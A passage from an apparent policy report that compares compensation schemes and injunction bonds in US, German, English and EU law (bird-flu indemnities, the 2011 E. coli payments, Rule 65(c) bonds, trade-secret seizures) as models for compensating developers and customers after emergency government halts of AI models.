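The US statute closest to this subject is section 606 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, which comes from the Communications Act of 1934. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the President may close any facility for wire communication, or let a government department use or control it. The President has a similar power over radio stations, which also applies in disasters and other national emergencies. Section 606(e) requires the President to determine "just compensation" and certify the amount to Congress, which must then appropriate the money. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it and may sue the United States for more.

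Suppose the government runs a company's network for three months and the President sets compensation at $8 million, but the company thinks $12 million is fair. It can accept the $8 million, or take $6 million and sue. If the court decides on $10 million, the company gets another $4 million. The early payment helps it survive the lawsuit, but withholding the other $2 million pressures it to accept a low offer.

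The statute sets no deadline for the President or Congress. An executive order delegates the President's role to the director of the White House science office, who would probably set the amount. When the government takes over a hydroelectric project in an emergency, however, the U.S. Code (2015) has a commission set the compensation. An AI statute could likewise assign that decision to a body that understands computing prices and had no part in ordering the halt.

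Section 606(e) probably doesn't provide compensation for closure. Subsection (d) lists the power to close a facility separately from the power to use or control it, and mentions compensation after the second power. Subsection (e) provides payment only for "such use or control". The 1940s bill that added the power over wire communications, printed in the Congressional Serial Set, had the same structure. An owner could argue that the compensation wording in subsection (d) applies to every power listed there, but subsection (e) makes that hard to accept.

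A statute that copied section 606(e) would probably pay nothing for an emergency halt, because a halt is a closure. It would also exclude customers, because the compensation goes to owners. Section 606(e) appears to have seen little use, so it is more helpful for drafting a scheme than for judging how well one works.

### Poultry destroyed because of bird flu

Payments for destroyed poultry have a much fuller record. When the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) requires a farm to destroy birds that have bird flu or were exposed to it, the agency pays their market value at the time. A farmer who raises a company's birds under contract can get a share, so Congress and federal agencies can choose to compensate people who have a contract but don't own the property.

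By April 2026 the bird flu outbreak that began in February 2022 had affected 212 million birds and 1,005 commercial flocks, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health's *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (2026). APHIS had committed $1.195 billion to these payments by February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025). Emergency money can come from the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury. APHIS therefore doesn't need a new vote in Congress for each outbreak, whereas the President would need one to pay compensation under section 606(e).

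The payments cover the birds but not the income a farm loses while its barns are empty, and new hens can take 20 weeks to start laying. Neighbouring farms get nothing if their flocks stay healthy, even when local controls stop them from moving their birds. These farms are the nearest equivalent to bystander customers. A bill introduced in 2025 would compensate every poultry producer in a control area, based on the producer's average income from its last five flocks.

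The scheme also offers some evidence on moral hazard. In the 2014–2015 outbreak, APHIS paid farms in full whether or not they had a biosecurity plan, which sets out precautions against infection. In 2016 it started requiring larger farms to declare that they had a plan and were following it, and in 2018 it added a check of the paperwork every two years. By November 2024, 67 commercial sites had still caught the disease at least twice in the current outbreak, and 19 of them three or more times, according to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024). APHIS had paid about $227 million to repeatedly infected sites, or 18% of the $1.25 billion it had paid in total.

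Since 31 December 2024, a previously infected farm has had to pass an inspection before restocking, and a video inspection every six months after that, to qualify for payment again. Farms near an infected site must also pass an inspection before bringing in birds. When APHIS reopened the rule for comment, it explained that a farm that ignores the inspectors' recommendations loses its right to payment for later infections in the same outbreak. The government offers free assessments, and APHIS shares the cost of repairs.

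APHIS said it wanted to stop farmers from neglecting precautions because they expected compensation. The figures don't show how often this happened. The $227 million seems to include payments for first infections, and even a careful farm near a wetland could have been infected twice, because wild birds were the main source of the disease. Farmers also had good reason to avoid infection, since it left their barns empty for months. APHIS found that no previously infected farm that volunteered for an inspection caught the disease again within 180 days. This suggests that inspections help, but farms that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest.

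APHIS's experience suggests that an AI statute shouldn't rely on paperwork. Almost any customer could write a plan for switching to a fallback model. It would be better to require a record showing that the customer had recently run its service on the fallback for an hour. The statute could exempt small customers, as APHIS exempts smaller farms from its biosecurity conditions. That exemption leaves out few birds, because more than 97% of turkeys and 99% of broiler chickens live on farms above the size limits.

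Calculating each claim individually had sometimes delayed APHIS's payments for cleaning infected barns, so in 2016 the agency introduced a flat rate per bird. It also publishes a table of animal values each year, which it expects will encourage farmers to report disease early. A farmer who knows what the government will pay has less reason to hide a sick flock. Compensation might similarly encourage an AI developer to report a dangerous model.

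### Cucumbers and the 2011 E. coli outbreak

In May 2011 health officials in Hamburg publicly named Spanish cucumbers as the likely source of an E. coli outbreak. It eventually made 4,075 people ill and killed 50, according to Food Safety News' *German Court Spanish Cucumber Grower Should Be Compensated for Being Wrongly Accused* (2015). The cucumbers carried a different strain of E. coli. Investigators had ruled them out by 1 June, as DW's *E. coli on the mind* (2011) reported, and later traced the outbreak to fenugreek sprouts. Many shoppers had already stopped buying salad vegetables. EU farmers put their losses at about €417 million a week, according to the Associated Press (2011).

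The EU compensated growers without deciding whether Hamburg had made a reasonable mistake. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 585/2011* covered cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces and endives, sweet peppers and courgettes that growers had withdrawn from sale or left unharvested between 26 May and 30 June 2011. The EU therefore paid Polish tomato growers as well as the Spanish cucumber growers whom officials had blamed, using money from its farm budget.

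The regulation set fixed rates by weight. Growers could get €24 for each 100 kg of cucumbers they withdrew, and members of a growers' organisation could also receive support under the ordinary rules. Farming News' *EU approves E.Coli compensation package* (2011) reported that the payments would cover at most half of a grower's losses at the usual farm price. Growers had to state that they hadn't received insurance money or other public funds for the same produce.

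The budget was initially €210 million, and the Commission would have cut all claims by the same proportion if they had exceeded it. Member states instead raised the budget to €227 million, which allowed the European Commission (2011) to announce that it would meet 100% of claims. Almost €71 million went to Spain and €46.4 million to Poland, according to Agence Europe's *E.coli* (2011). But the claims covered only what the fixed rates allowed, and the whole budget was a little more than half of what farmers said they were losing in a single week.

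Growers who had sold their crop at a very low price got no compensation for the lost revenue. Importers got nothing either, and Alun Davies (2011), then a Welsh farm minister, said publicly that they were angry about it. These exclusions left some businesses with real losses uncompensated, but they made claims easier to check, because inspectors can weigh withdrawn cucumbers more easily than they can work out what the cucumbers would have sold for without the scare.

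The scheme was quick. The Commission adopted the regulation about three weeks after the crisis began, most claims were due by 11 July, and national authorities had to pay by 15 October. Growers' organisations handled many of the claims. Inspectors had to check only a tenth of the produce those organisations withdrew, but all of the produce independent growers withdrew. An AI statute could similarly let cloud companies file claims for their customers, using billing records to show which service stopped and for how long.

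Suing Hamburg took much longer. Frunet, a Spanish company that officials had named, won a ruling in 2015 that the city owed it compensation. Frunet and another named company had claimed €2.28 million, but they could recover only the extra losses from being named, not the losses that the scare caused all growers. HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis* reports that the companies settled after about six years, apparently for a six-figure sum. Two rocket growers sued over general warnings against eating salad, lost in Berlin and withdrew their appeals when the judges indicated that they would fail, according to *2011 EHEC crisis* by Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that defended the state.

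### German law on people who only appeared dangerous

German police law is more generous to people officials mistake for a danger. State laws generally provide compensation for people who did not cause a danger but whom officials had to act against anyway. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice extended this to people who only appeared to be a danger. Courts judge whether an order was lawful by what officials could have known at the time, but they decide compensation by what turned out to be true, so the government can owe compensation for a lawful order.

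Suppose German officials order a company to switch off its servers because the servers seem to be attacking a hospital, but the real attacker turns out to have forged their address. The order was lawful if the evidence justified it, but the company could still claim compensation. It would lose that claim if it was responsible for the false impression, for example by simulating an attack without telling anyone.

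The law in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, limits the compensation a company can recover. It covers ordinary lost earnings, but larger lost profits only where refusing them would cause undue hardship. It pays nothing if the measure protected the claimant's own property. It also compensates for unlawful orders without requiring proof that an official was at fault.

These rules are a good model for paying the recipient of a mistaken order, but they help the recipient's customers much less, because the customers' losses are indirect. They also have not led to general compensation when the government closes a whole industry. In 2024 hotel companies in Bremen lost a claim over pandemic closures and failed to show that state aid unfairly disadvantaged large companies, according to *Ausgestaltung der staatlichen Corona-Hilfen* (2024), a press release from Germany's Federal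 Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof).

Claimants who have to prove fault can wait years for a decision. In May 2016 Bavaria warned the public about a sausage maker's products and ordered a recall, without exempting products that the company had pasteurised again inside their packaging. In January 2023 a Munich appeals court held the state liable for two-thirds of the loss caused by the lack of an exemption, in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern, the state's legal database. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set that ruling aside in December 2024 and sent the case back, so the insolvent company's administrator still had no final decision more than eight years after the warning.

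### Cranberries and Tris-treated sleepwear

A government can still decide to pay compensation after the event if no scheme exists. On 9 November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced that some cranberries from Washington and Oregon contained residues of aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Sales collapsed across the country, although most berries were clean. In spring 1960 the Eisenhower administration agreed to compensate growers for clean berries they couldn't sell, with roughly $10 million available.

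The payments compensated bystanders, since the contamination was real but most growers had nothing to do with it. The administration seems to have used money the Agriculture Department already had for supporting farm markets, which would help explain why growers waited only months for a decision.

Clothing companies waited much longer for compensation after the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's sleepwear treated with Tris in April 1977. Companies had used Tris, a flame retardant, to meet federal fire-safety standards before tests linked it to cancer. A federal judge set the ban aside that June because the commission had not followed the proper procedure, but by then the clothes were very hard to sell. Congress passed a compensation bill in 1978, but President Carter vetoed it, partly because he didn't want the government to insure companies whose products turned out to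 be dangerous.

Congress tried again, and in December 1982 President Reagan signed a law that let companies claim their losses in the US Claims Court. This was more than five and a half years after the ban, and the companies still had to prove their losses. Tris was probably dangerous, so the case for paying them rested less on the ban being a mistake than on the government's part in persuading them to use Tris. An AI company might make a similar argument if an agency had required the feature that later led to a halt.

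Special legislation is less reliable than it would seem from the cranberry and Tris cases alone. The US government banned cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, in 1969. Food companies asked Congress to compensate them for stock they could no longer sell, but no such bill became law. The tomato growers who lost in court over the 2008 salmonella warning apparently got no special payment either. Congress is more likely to compensate an industry with well-organised companies in many districts than thousands of software firms that share only a cloud provider.

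### Wrongful convictions

People wrongly convicted of federal crimes can claim compensation from the US government, but they must meet a strict test and the amount is capped. Sections 1495 and 2513 of Title 28 of the US Code allow up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or up to $100,000 for each year after a death sentence. The Court of Federal Claims decides the amount, but the limits work much like a tariff because the court doesn't have to value everything a person lost in prison. Congress set these limits in 2004, replacing a total limit of $5,000, and did not link them to inflation.

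To qualify, a claimant must show that a court cleared them because they were not guilty, or that they were pardoned because they were innocent. They must also show that they didn't commit the acts charged, or that the acts were no crime, and that they didn't bring about the prosecution through their own "misconduct or neglect". Winning an appeal is therefore not enough. In *United States v. Graham* (2010), an appeals court upheld the refusal of a certificate to the former head of a West Virginia agency for older people. The same court had earlier overturned his conviction, but the trial judge found that his own conduct had helped to bring about the prosecution.

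A test like this would exclude most halted AI developers. If the government withdrew an order before a court ruled, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, the developer would have nothing to show that the suspicion was wrong. Careless record-keeping that caused a false alarm might also count as neglect. Bystander customers should find the test much easier to pass, because they would need to show only that nobody had suspected their own workload.

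The table compares the schemes. The German entry describes police-law compensation, not lawsuits over an official's fault.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who can claim | What it pays | Who decides | Source of money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 606(e) | Government use or control of communications facilities | Owners | Just compensation; 75% if the owner disputes the amount | President, then a court | Congress must appropriate it | No deadline |
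| US bird-flu payments | Required destruction of poultry | Owners and contract farmers | Market value of the birds | APHIS | Agriculture Department funds and Treasury borrowing | Flat rates speed up some payments |
| EU vegetable payments | 2011 market collapse | Growers | Fixed rates for withdrawn or unharvested crops | National authorities | EU farm budget | Under five months |
| German police law | Order against someone who only appeared dangerous | Mainly the person targeted | Mostly direct losses and ordinary earnings | Authority, then a court | State or local government | Varies |
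| Cranberry payments | 1959 contamination warning | Growers with clean berries | Part of the value of unsold berries | Agriculture Department | Apparently existing farm funds | Decision within months |
| Tris law | 1977 sleepwear ban | Affected businesses | Proven losses | US Claims Court | Treasury | Over five years before claims could start |
| Wrongful-conviction law | Conviction and imprisonment | People who prove innocence | Up to $50,000 or $100,000 a year | Court of Federal Claims | Treasury | Often years |

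### Why farm payments are a limited guide to computing

Chickens and cucumbers have market prices, and an inspector can count or weigh them. A customer whose computing is halted also has a bill showing its price, but the customer's main loss may be a delayed product launch or clients who went elsewhere. The farm schemes mostly avoid paying for such losses. They are evidence that a government can pay quickly for losses that are easy to measure, but little evidence of how it would handle losses that are not.

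Computing losses also depend more on how well the customer can recover. A farmer can't recover a destroyed flock, but a customer with a recent checkpoint may lose only a few hours of work, and one that can switch to another model may lose almost nothing. The loss can also change within months as customers build their products around a new model. APHIS updates its table of values once a year, which would probably be too slow for AI services.

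A laboratory test usually shows whether a flock has bird flu, but experts still disagree about how dangerous the flaw in Fable 5 was. Farmers also rarely benefit from another farm's infection, whereas an AI company could gain customers from a rival's shutdown. Experience with farm compensation therefore can't show how many false or exaggerated reports an AI scheme would receive.

### Choices for an AI statute

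A legislature could use the German rule to compensate customers for reasonable mistakes without treating the official as a wrongdoer. The order stays lawful, but the government pays if the danger turns out not to have been real. The rule is sensible for a developer or compute provider that receives an order. Someone must still establish whether the danger was real, which may take years or depend on secret evidence.

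Bystander customers could be paid before that question is answered. The EU paid growers because they had lost their market, whatever the explanation, and an AI statute could pay customers because an order had stopped a service they were paying for. The argument for paying them is that they bear a cost of protecting everyone else. The statute would have to say whether indirect customers are covered too. Covering only direct customers would be simplest, but a hospital using a software firm's product might lose more than the firm does. The statute could let the firm claim for its clients if it passes the money on. NC12, the British proposal, left such questions to the High Court.

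The legislature would also have to decide whether foreign customers qualify. The EU could pay Spanish growers for a German mistake because both countries share a farm budget. Congress has less reason to compensate a British firm for a US halt, but excluding foreign customers would leave out many of the people who lost access in June 2026.

A cap is probably unavoidable, since a halt to a popular model could affect millions of people. A cap on the whole fund protects the budget, but it can delay every payment. The EU regulation barred payments until the Commission had added up all the claims and decided whether to reduce them. A limit for each customer avoids that delay and favours small firms, which are less able to absorb a loss. This limit should rise with inflation, which the limits for wrongful convictions do not.

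Advance payment matters most to those small firms. Section 606(e) gives an owner 75% of the amount the President sets while it sues for more, but the owner must first wait for the President to set that amount and for Congress to provide the money. An AI statute could instead require the government to pay a fixed rate for each halted hour within, say, 30 days, and let customers with larger losses claim the rest later. The government would need a right to recover the money if the customer turned out to be the source of the danger. A fixed rate would overpay customers who had lost very little, but setting it low would limit the overpayment.

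### Taxpayers or an industry levy

Taxpayers fund most of these schemes. This makes sense when officials have made a mistake, because the public chose to give them the power and benefits from its use. It also makes the government bear some of the cost of its errors. But relying on Congress to approve the money after each halt would leave customers in much the same position as the sleepwear companies. A permanent fund with the right to borrow from the Treasury would be more dependable.

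An industry levy is the main alternative. In Germany, livestock owners pay into regional funds that help compensate farmers for animals lost to disease. US vaccine buyers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against, which funds compensation for people injured by vaccines. An AI levy could take a small share of each cloud bill. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer spending $100,000 a month would pay $1,200 a year, and the levy would raise $200 million from $200 billion of spending across the industry.

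A levy would make the people who profit from AI pay for its risks, but it would also let the government order careless halts at the industry's expense. Providers would probably pass the levy on in their prices, so customers would fund much of their own compensation. A new levy might also have raised very little by the time of the first halt.

Combining the levy with taxpayer money would deal with most of these problems. The levy could pay for bystanders' losses when the danger was real, because those losses are part of the cost of running dangerous systems. Taxpayers could pay when the halt was unlawful or the danger did not exist. The fund would pay customers first, borrowing if necessary, so they would not have to wait for an independent review. If the review later found that the government had been wrong, the fund would recover the money from the Treasury. If it found that someone had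 knowingly sent a false report, the government could try to recover the money from that person.

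## How security bonds have worked in injunctions and seizures

A compensation fund pays customers with public money after a halt, whereas a security bond requires the person requesting the halt to put up money before it begins. US federal courts generally require bonds from people seeking urgent orders before trial, and the cases show how judges choose the amount, who can claim it and how badly it can fall short. Many of these cases were ordinary business disputes, but the judges, like an official dealing with a suspect AI model, had to stop something before anyone could establish who was right.

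### What Rule 65(c) requires

The requirement comes from Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. A court may issue a temporary restraining order (TRO) or a preliminary injunction "only if the movant gives security", where the movant is the party asking for the order. A judge grants a preliminary injunction after notice to the other side, and it usually lasts until trial.

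Suppose a bank asks a federal court to stop an AI company from running a model that seems to be breaking into the bank's systems. If the bank can't safely wait for the company to respond, it can seek a temporary restraining order without notifying the company. The bank must swear to specific facts that show immediate and irreparable harm, and its lawyer must explain any attempt to give notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for a similar period. The company can ask the judge to lift the order after giving the bank two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees.

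The judge also sets the amount of the bank's security. It should cover the costs and damages of a party that the order wrongfully restrains, and courts often expect that party to supply the evidence. *Tinnus v. Telebrands* (2015) cites an earlier case in which the defendants wanted bonds of $5 million and $10 million but offered nothing to support those figures. The judge in that case set the bond at $100,000.

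The bank can deposit cash with the court or pay a surety, often an insurance company, to guarantee the amount. Robertson (2026), in *Preserving Preliminary Relief*, cites a 1974 estimate that sureties charge about $20 a year for each $1,000. At that rate, a $10 million bond costs $200,000 a year, which a bank could easily afford. But a surety may also require collateral, which a small requester may not have.

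The AI company can claim on the bond by filing a motion in the same case. It has to prove its loss and show that the order was wrongful. In *Nintendo of America, Inc. v. Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc.* (Thompson, 1994), the federal appeals court in San Francisco defined an order as wrongful if the restrained party had the right all along to do what the order stopped. An order can be wrongful even if the evidence for it looked convincing at the time, so a bond can cover a reasonable mistake.

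An AI statute could undo this by accident. If it let a court halt a model on reasonable suspicion of danger, the developer would arguably have no right to keep the model running once such suspicion existed, and the halt would not be wrongful even if investigators later found nothing. To cover reasonable mistakes, the statute would have to make the bond payable whenever the danger turned out not to exist.

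The Second Circuit held in *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014) that a judge can award damages from an applicant's bond even after the applicant drops its case, as long as the judge first finds that the restraint was wrongful. This rule solves a problem that arose when the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order to Anthropic before any court had ruled on it.

### The Game Genie's $15 million bond

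*Nintendo v. Galoob* offers a good example of a bond that worked. In May 1990 the toy company Lewis Galoob announced the Game Genie, a device that let players change Nintendo's video games, for example by making a character immortal. Shops and other buyers immediately ordered more than 550,000. A month later Nintendo won a preliminary injunction against the device on copyright grounds. The judge first set the bond at $100,000, then raised it to $5 million and finally to $15 million. Nintendo objected each time but paid. Galoob won at trial, and the judge lifted the injunction in July 1991.

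The judge then estimated how many Game Genies Galoob would have sold without the ban. One in ten owners of a Nintendo console had bought a particular Nintendo joystick, so the judge assumed the Game Genie would have done at least as well and sold 3.4 million units over its lifetime. Galoob had sold one million since the ban ended and expected to sell another 800,000, which left 1.6 million lost sales. At a profit of $9.46 each, those sales would have earned Galoob about $15.1 million. Interest and the cost of stopping and restarting production brought the total loss to just over $15.9 million.

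Galoob therefore recovered about 94% of its loss. It would have recovered less than 1% if the bond had stayed at $100,000. Nintendo argued that customers had waited a year before buying the device, but the trial judge thought this defied common sense. An AI developer might face the same argument after a halt, and a similar comparison with other products could help it respond. It would also need patience, because the appeals court did not uphold Galoob's award until 1994.

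### Why the bond is usually the limit

The Supreme Court said in a footnote to *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983) that someone harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. Lower courts have concluded that the claim also cannot exceed the bond. Posner (1983) applied this limit in *Coyne-Delany Co. v. Capital Development Board* to a bond that a judge had set in a hurry.

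Coyne-Delany made toilet flush valves. After its valves malfunctioned twice in an Illinois prison, the state's building agency specified a competitor's valves for the next phase of the work. Coyne-Delany sued two days before the agency was due to open the bids and obtained a temporary restraining order the next day. The agency asked for a $50,000 bond, but the judge expected the order to last only a week and required $5,000. A second judge then granted a preliminary injunction and refused to raise the bond. By the time an appeals court reversed the injunction more than nine months later, the lowest bid, $214,000, had lapsed. The same contractor won the new round of bidding at $270,000.

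The agency claimed the $56,000 difference, but Posner held that it could recover no more than $5,000 and might not get even that. He wrote that a wrongfully restrained party should normally receive its damages up to the amount of the bond, and that the applicant's good faith alone is not enough reason to deny them. But the law had changed after the injunction, so he sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the change. A judge can also reduce or refuse payment if the restrained party failed to limit its own losses. After an AI halt, this could affect a company that had a fallback model and didn't use it.

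Posner gave two reasons for the cap. People who lose lawsuits in the United States don't usually have to pay the winner's legal fees, so it would be odd to make them pay unlimited damages for an injunction they had sought honestly. A cap also lets an applicant know in advance the most it could owe, and drop the case if the bond is too high. The First Circuit applied the same limit in *Global NAPs v. Verizon New England* (2007). *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service* cites that decision in limiting what an environmental group could owe to the $10,000 it had deposited.

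The second reason is weaker for AI halts, because a requester that drops its application to halt a dangerous model leaves everyone else exposed to the danger.

A cap makes the size of the bond very important. Mead Johnson won an injunction that stopped its competitor, Abbott Laboratories, from calling its infant formula the "1st Choice of Doctors". Abbott wanted a $50 million bond. The trial judge set it at $1 million, counting only the cost of new labels and promotional material, even though Mead Johnson accepted that each percentage point of market share was worth about $10 million to Abbott. Easterbrook (2000), in *Mead Johnson & Company v. Abbott Laboratories*, reversed the injunction but could not repair the loss. He advised judges to "err on the high side", because a restrained party must still prove its damages when the bond is high, but cannot recover its full loss when the bond is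 too low.

In *Mead Johnson & Co. v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000), Abbott asked the Seventh Circuit to let the trial judge raise the bond after the injunction had ended. The court refused, because allowing this would leave applicants unable to limit their exposure. A court can increase a bond while an injunction is in force, but the increase covers only later harm.

A requester who acts in bad faith may owe more than the bond. Posner left open whether the injured party could seek the extra money by motion in the same case or would have to file a separate lawsuit for malicious prosecution. A developer whose computing was halted because of a false report might recover its full loss if it could prove the report was a lie.

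### The government's exemption

Rule 65(c) exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies from giving security. If a shutdown statute required the Homeland Security Secretary to ask a federal court to order a halt, the court could not make the department post a bond unless the statute overrode the rule.

Exempting the federal government from posting a bond in effect also excuses it from paying for a mistaken injunction. The government can always pay, so it doesn't need a bond as a guarantee, but federal law generally treats the bond as the only source of liability. *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc*, a 1976 appeals court decision, held that there is no underlying duty to compensate the victim apart from the bond.

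Congress could continue to exempt the government from posting a bond but make it liable for a wrongful halt as if it had posted one, up to an amount the court sets at the start. The compensation would come from public funds, and Congress would have to waive sovereign immunity to allow it.

Rule 65(c) does not exempt state governments from posting a bond, but state courts have their own rules, and California's exempt public bodies. If SB 1047 had become law and the state's Attorney General had asked a California court to stop a model, the state would not have had to post a bond.

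### Small bonds and the 2025 memorandum

The rule seems to make security compulsory for everyone else, but judges often require a token amount or nothing at all. They are most likely to do this when someone sues the government over constitutional rights or cannot afford a bond. Their decisions are hard to predict. In the 1990s, two groups of retirees sued separately over cuts to their benefits, and one had to post $250 while the other had to post $7 million (Overley, 2025, *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice*).

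Some judges consider both the defendant's costs and the plaintiff's means when they set a bond. After an oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands contaminated nearby water supplies, a judge ordered its owners to supply bottled water to residents who couldn't afford it, and required those residents to post $50,000 between them as security. Judge Bibas upheld the amount on appeal because it balanced the cost to one of the owners against what the residents could pay.

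The Trump administration tried to make bonds larger in suits against the government. On 6 March 2025, the White House's *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* told agencies to request security equal to the government's potential costs whenever they could show that an injunction would cost it money. Senator Grassley supported the policy. He argued that courts had routinely ignored a binding rule and that mistaken injunctions could cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Overley reported that the Justice Department was soon asking for large bonds in many cases.

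Judges mostly refused the government's requests for injunction bonds. ABA Journal's *Trump seeks money bond for injunction requests* names Adam Abelson in Maryland and Loren AliKhan in Washington, D.C., among those who refused. Robertson notes that the judge in a case about diversity programmes set "a nominal bond of zero dollars". Other judges in 2025 dismissed the government's request in a sentence or two.

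Robertson agrees with most of these results but finds the reasoning weak. One judge required no bond because the plaintiffs were likely to win, so the government was unlikely to suffer any wrongful loss. But judges seldom grant a preliminary injunction to someone who seems unlikely to win, so this reasoning would eliminate almost every bond. This would be a particular problem for AI halts, because a judge alarmed enough to stop a model might also think the requester was probably right and set a low bond, leaving the developer with little protection if the alarm was false.

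Early orders are wrong often enough for bonds to matter. Judges issued 34 nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration before the Supreme Court restricted such orders in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). A year later, courts had vacated five of them, generally because a reviewing court found that the judge had erred. The government had no security to claim on in cases where the judge had required no bond.

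The memorandum could also affect companies that challenge an AI halt. The government posts no bond when it orders a halt. But if a customer such as Legion LegalTech asks for a preliminary injunction to restore service, the government can ask the court to make that customer post one. The memorandum covers only financial costs to the government, which may be small when a court lets a private model run again. Judges could also waive the bond, as they did in many of the 2025 cases. Even so, the threat of a large bond might deter a small firm from suing.

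### Seizure laws that go beyond the bond

Congress has removed the cap in some areas. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 governs injunctions in labour disputes, and in *Michigan American Federation v. Matrix Human Services* (2009) the Sixth Circuit held that an employer could recover under it even though the judge had never required a bond.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is a better model for emergency halts. It lets the owner of a trade secret ask a court, in extraordinary circumstances, to seize property without warning to keep the secret from spreading. The court must hold a hearing within seven days, and the applicant must give enough security to cover damages to anyone wrongfully harmed by the seizure. Anyone who suffers a loss from a "wrongful or excessive" seizure can sue the applicant, and the act expressly provides that the security does not limit what third parties can recover.

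The act takes its remedies from a law on counterfeit goods, section 1116(d)(11) of Title 15 of the US Code. Claimants can recover lost profits, the cost of materials and loss of goodwill, and usually their legal fees. They can also get punitive damages if the applicant acted in bad faith. In *Waco International v. KHK Scaffolding Houston* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted that a seizure under the counterfeiting law can be wrongful even if the applicant was honest, provided most of the goods were legitimate.

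Suppose a chip designer believes that a former engineer has put its secret designs on a rented server. A court orders the server seized, though it also holds the data of 40 unrelated firms. If copying and deleting the engineer's files would have been enough, the seizure was probably excessive, and the 40 firms could sue the chip designer for lost profits. The words "any person" and "excessive" give bystanders and victims of overbroad orders a claim that Rule 65(c) does not provide.

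Courts have seldom ordered seizures under the 2016 act, so there is little evidence of how well third-party claims work. The act covers the seizure of property to protect trade secrets, not an order to stop running an AI system, so Congress would have to copy its wording into a shutdown statute.

### English, German and EU rules

In England, an applicant for an interim injunction normally gives the court an undertaking in damages, a promise to pay for losses the order causes if the court later decides the applicant should bear them. The promise usually has no upper limit. Because the applicant may be unable to pay, a judge can require a deposit or guarantee to support the promise, but the amount of that security does not cap the claim.

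Public authorities usually do not have to promise compensation when they seek an injunction. In the 1970s the British government ordered the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche to cut the prices of Librium and Valium. The company argued that the order was invalid. The government sought an injunction to enforce it but refused to give an undertaking, a promise to compensate the company if the injunction proved unjustified. The House of Lords ruled in 1974 that the government did not have to give one when enforcing a law that appeared valid, unless the company could show a good reason to require it.

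*Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013) extended this approach to third parties' losses. The authority, which regulated financial firms, had frozen the assets of companies it suspected of selling shares unlawfully. Barclays, which held some of their accounts, wanted the authority to promise to cover innocent third parties' losses. The Supreme Court refused to require this. It accepted that private applicants normally have to protect third parties, but it was concerned that the risk of having to cover such losses could discourage a regulator from doing its duty. The authority did agree to pay third parties' costs of complying with the freeze.

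A compute provider that received a court order would be in much the same position as Barclays. It might recover the cost of finding and stopping the right workloads, but not the revenue it lost from other customers. Those customers would probably get nothing if the applicant were a public authority.

Under section 945 of Germany's code of civil procedure, a private applicant whose interim order proves to have been unjustified from the start must compensate the opponent for the harm caused by enforcing it. The opponent doesn't have to prove fault, and there is no cap. A company that wins an order may therefore hesitate to enforce it. When the police or another authority issues its own order without going to court, Germany's police-law compensation rules apply instead.

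EU law on intellectual property leaves some of the rules on compensation to each country. Article 9(7) of the Enforcement Directive, which Comparative Patent Remedies (2024) quotes, lets courts order an applicant to pay "appropriate compensation" if an interim measure lapses or proves unjustified. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in *Mylan AB contre Gilead Sciences Finland Oy* (2024). Gilead had obtained an interim order in Finland against Mylan's version of an HIV medicine, relying on an extension of its patent protection that later proved invalid. Mylan claimed about €2.4 million under Finland's strict liability rule, according to IPKat (2024).

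The court allowed strict liability as long as judges can adjust the damages to the circumstances, including whether the defendant contributed to its own loss. It did not follow the advice of its Advocate General, who had opposed strict liability (Richter, 2024). Countries may still choose to require fault. For AI, the power to adjust damages would let a court award less to a developer whose careless logging had caused a false alarm.

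The table compares the rules. The English and German entries cover orders that an applicant obtains from a civil court.

| Rule | Does an honest requester pay? | Limit | Who can claim | If a public authority applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 65(c) | Normally | The bond | The restrained party | The United States posts nothing |
| US seizure laws | Yes, if the seizure was wrongful | Proven loss | Anyone harmed | Designed for private applicants |
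| English undertaking | Normally | Usually none | The defendant, and others if the undertaking covers them | Usually gives no undertaking |
| German section 945 | Yes | Proven loss | The opponent | Separate rules cover an authority's own orders |
| EU Article 9(7) | Depends on the country | "Appropriate" compensation | The defendant | Applies to intellectual property disputes |

### A rival, a safety evaluator and a compute provider

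A bond works best against a rival company, which usually has money and stands to gain from the halt. Easterbrook wanted bonds to reflect full costs because business rivals often use litigation to impose losses on each other. Under the English and German rules, a rival would owe the developer's whole loss, and no one would have to predict it. A statute based on the seizure laws would also make the rival liable for the losses of bystander customers, and for punitive damages if it had acted in bad faith.

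But a rival can avoid all of these rules by tipping off an official instead of applying to a court. Under the House bill, the Secretary could act on a tip that cost the rival nothing. A bond would deter rivals only if the statute required them to apply formally for a halt, or if officials could demand security before acting on a rival's report. Officials could hardly ignore a credible warning of catastrophe, though, because the company that sent it had not posted security.

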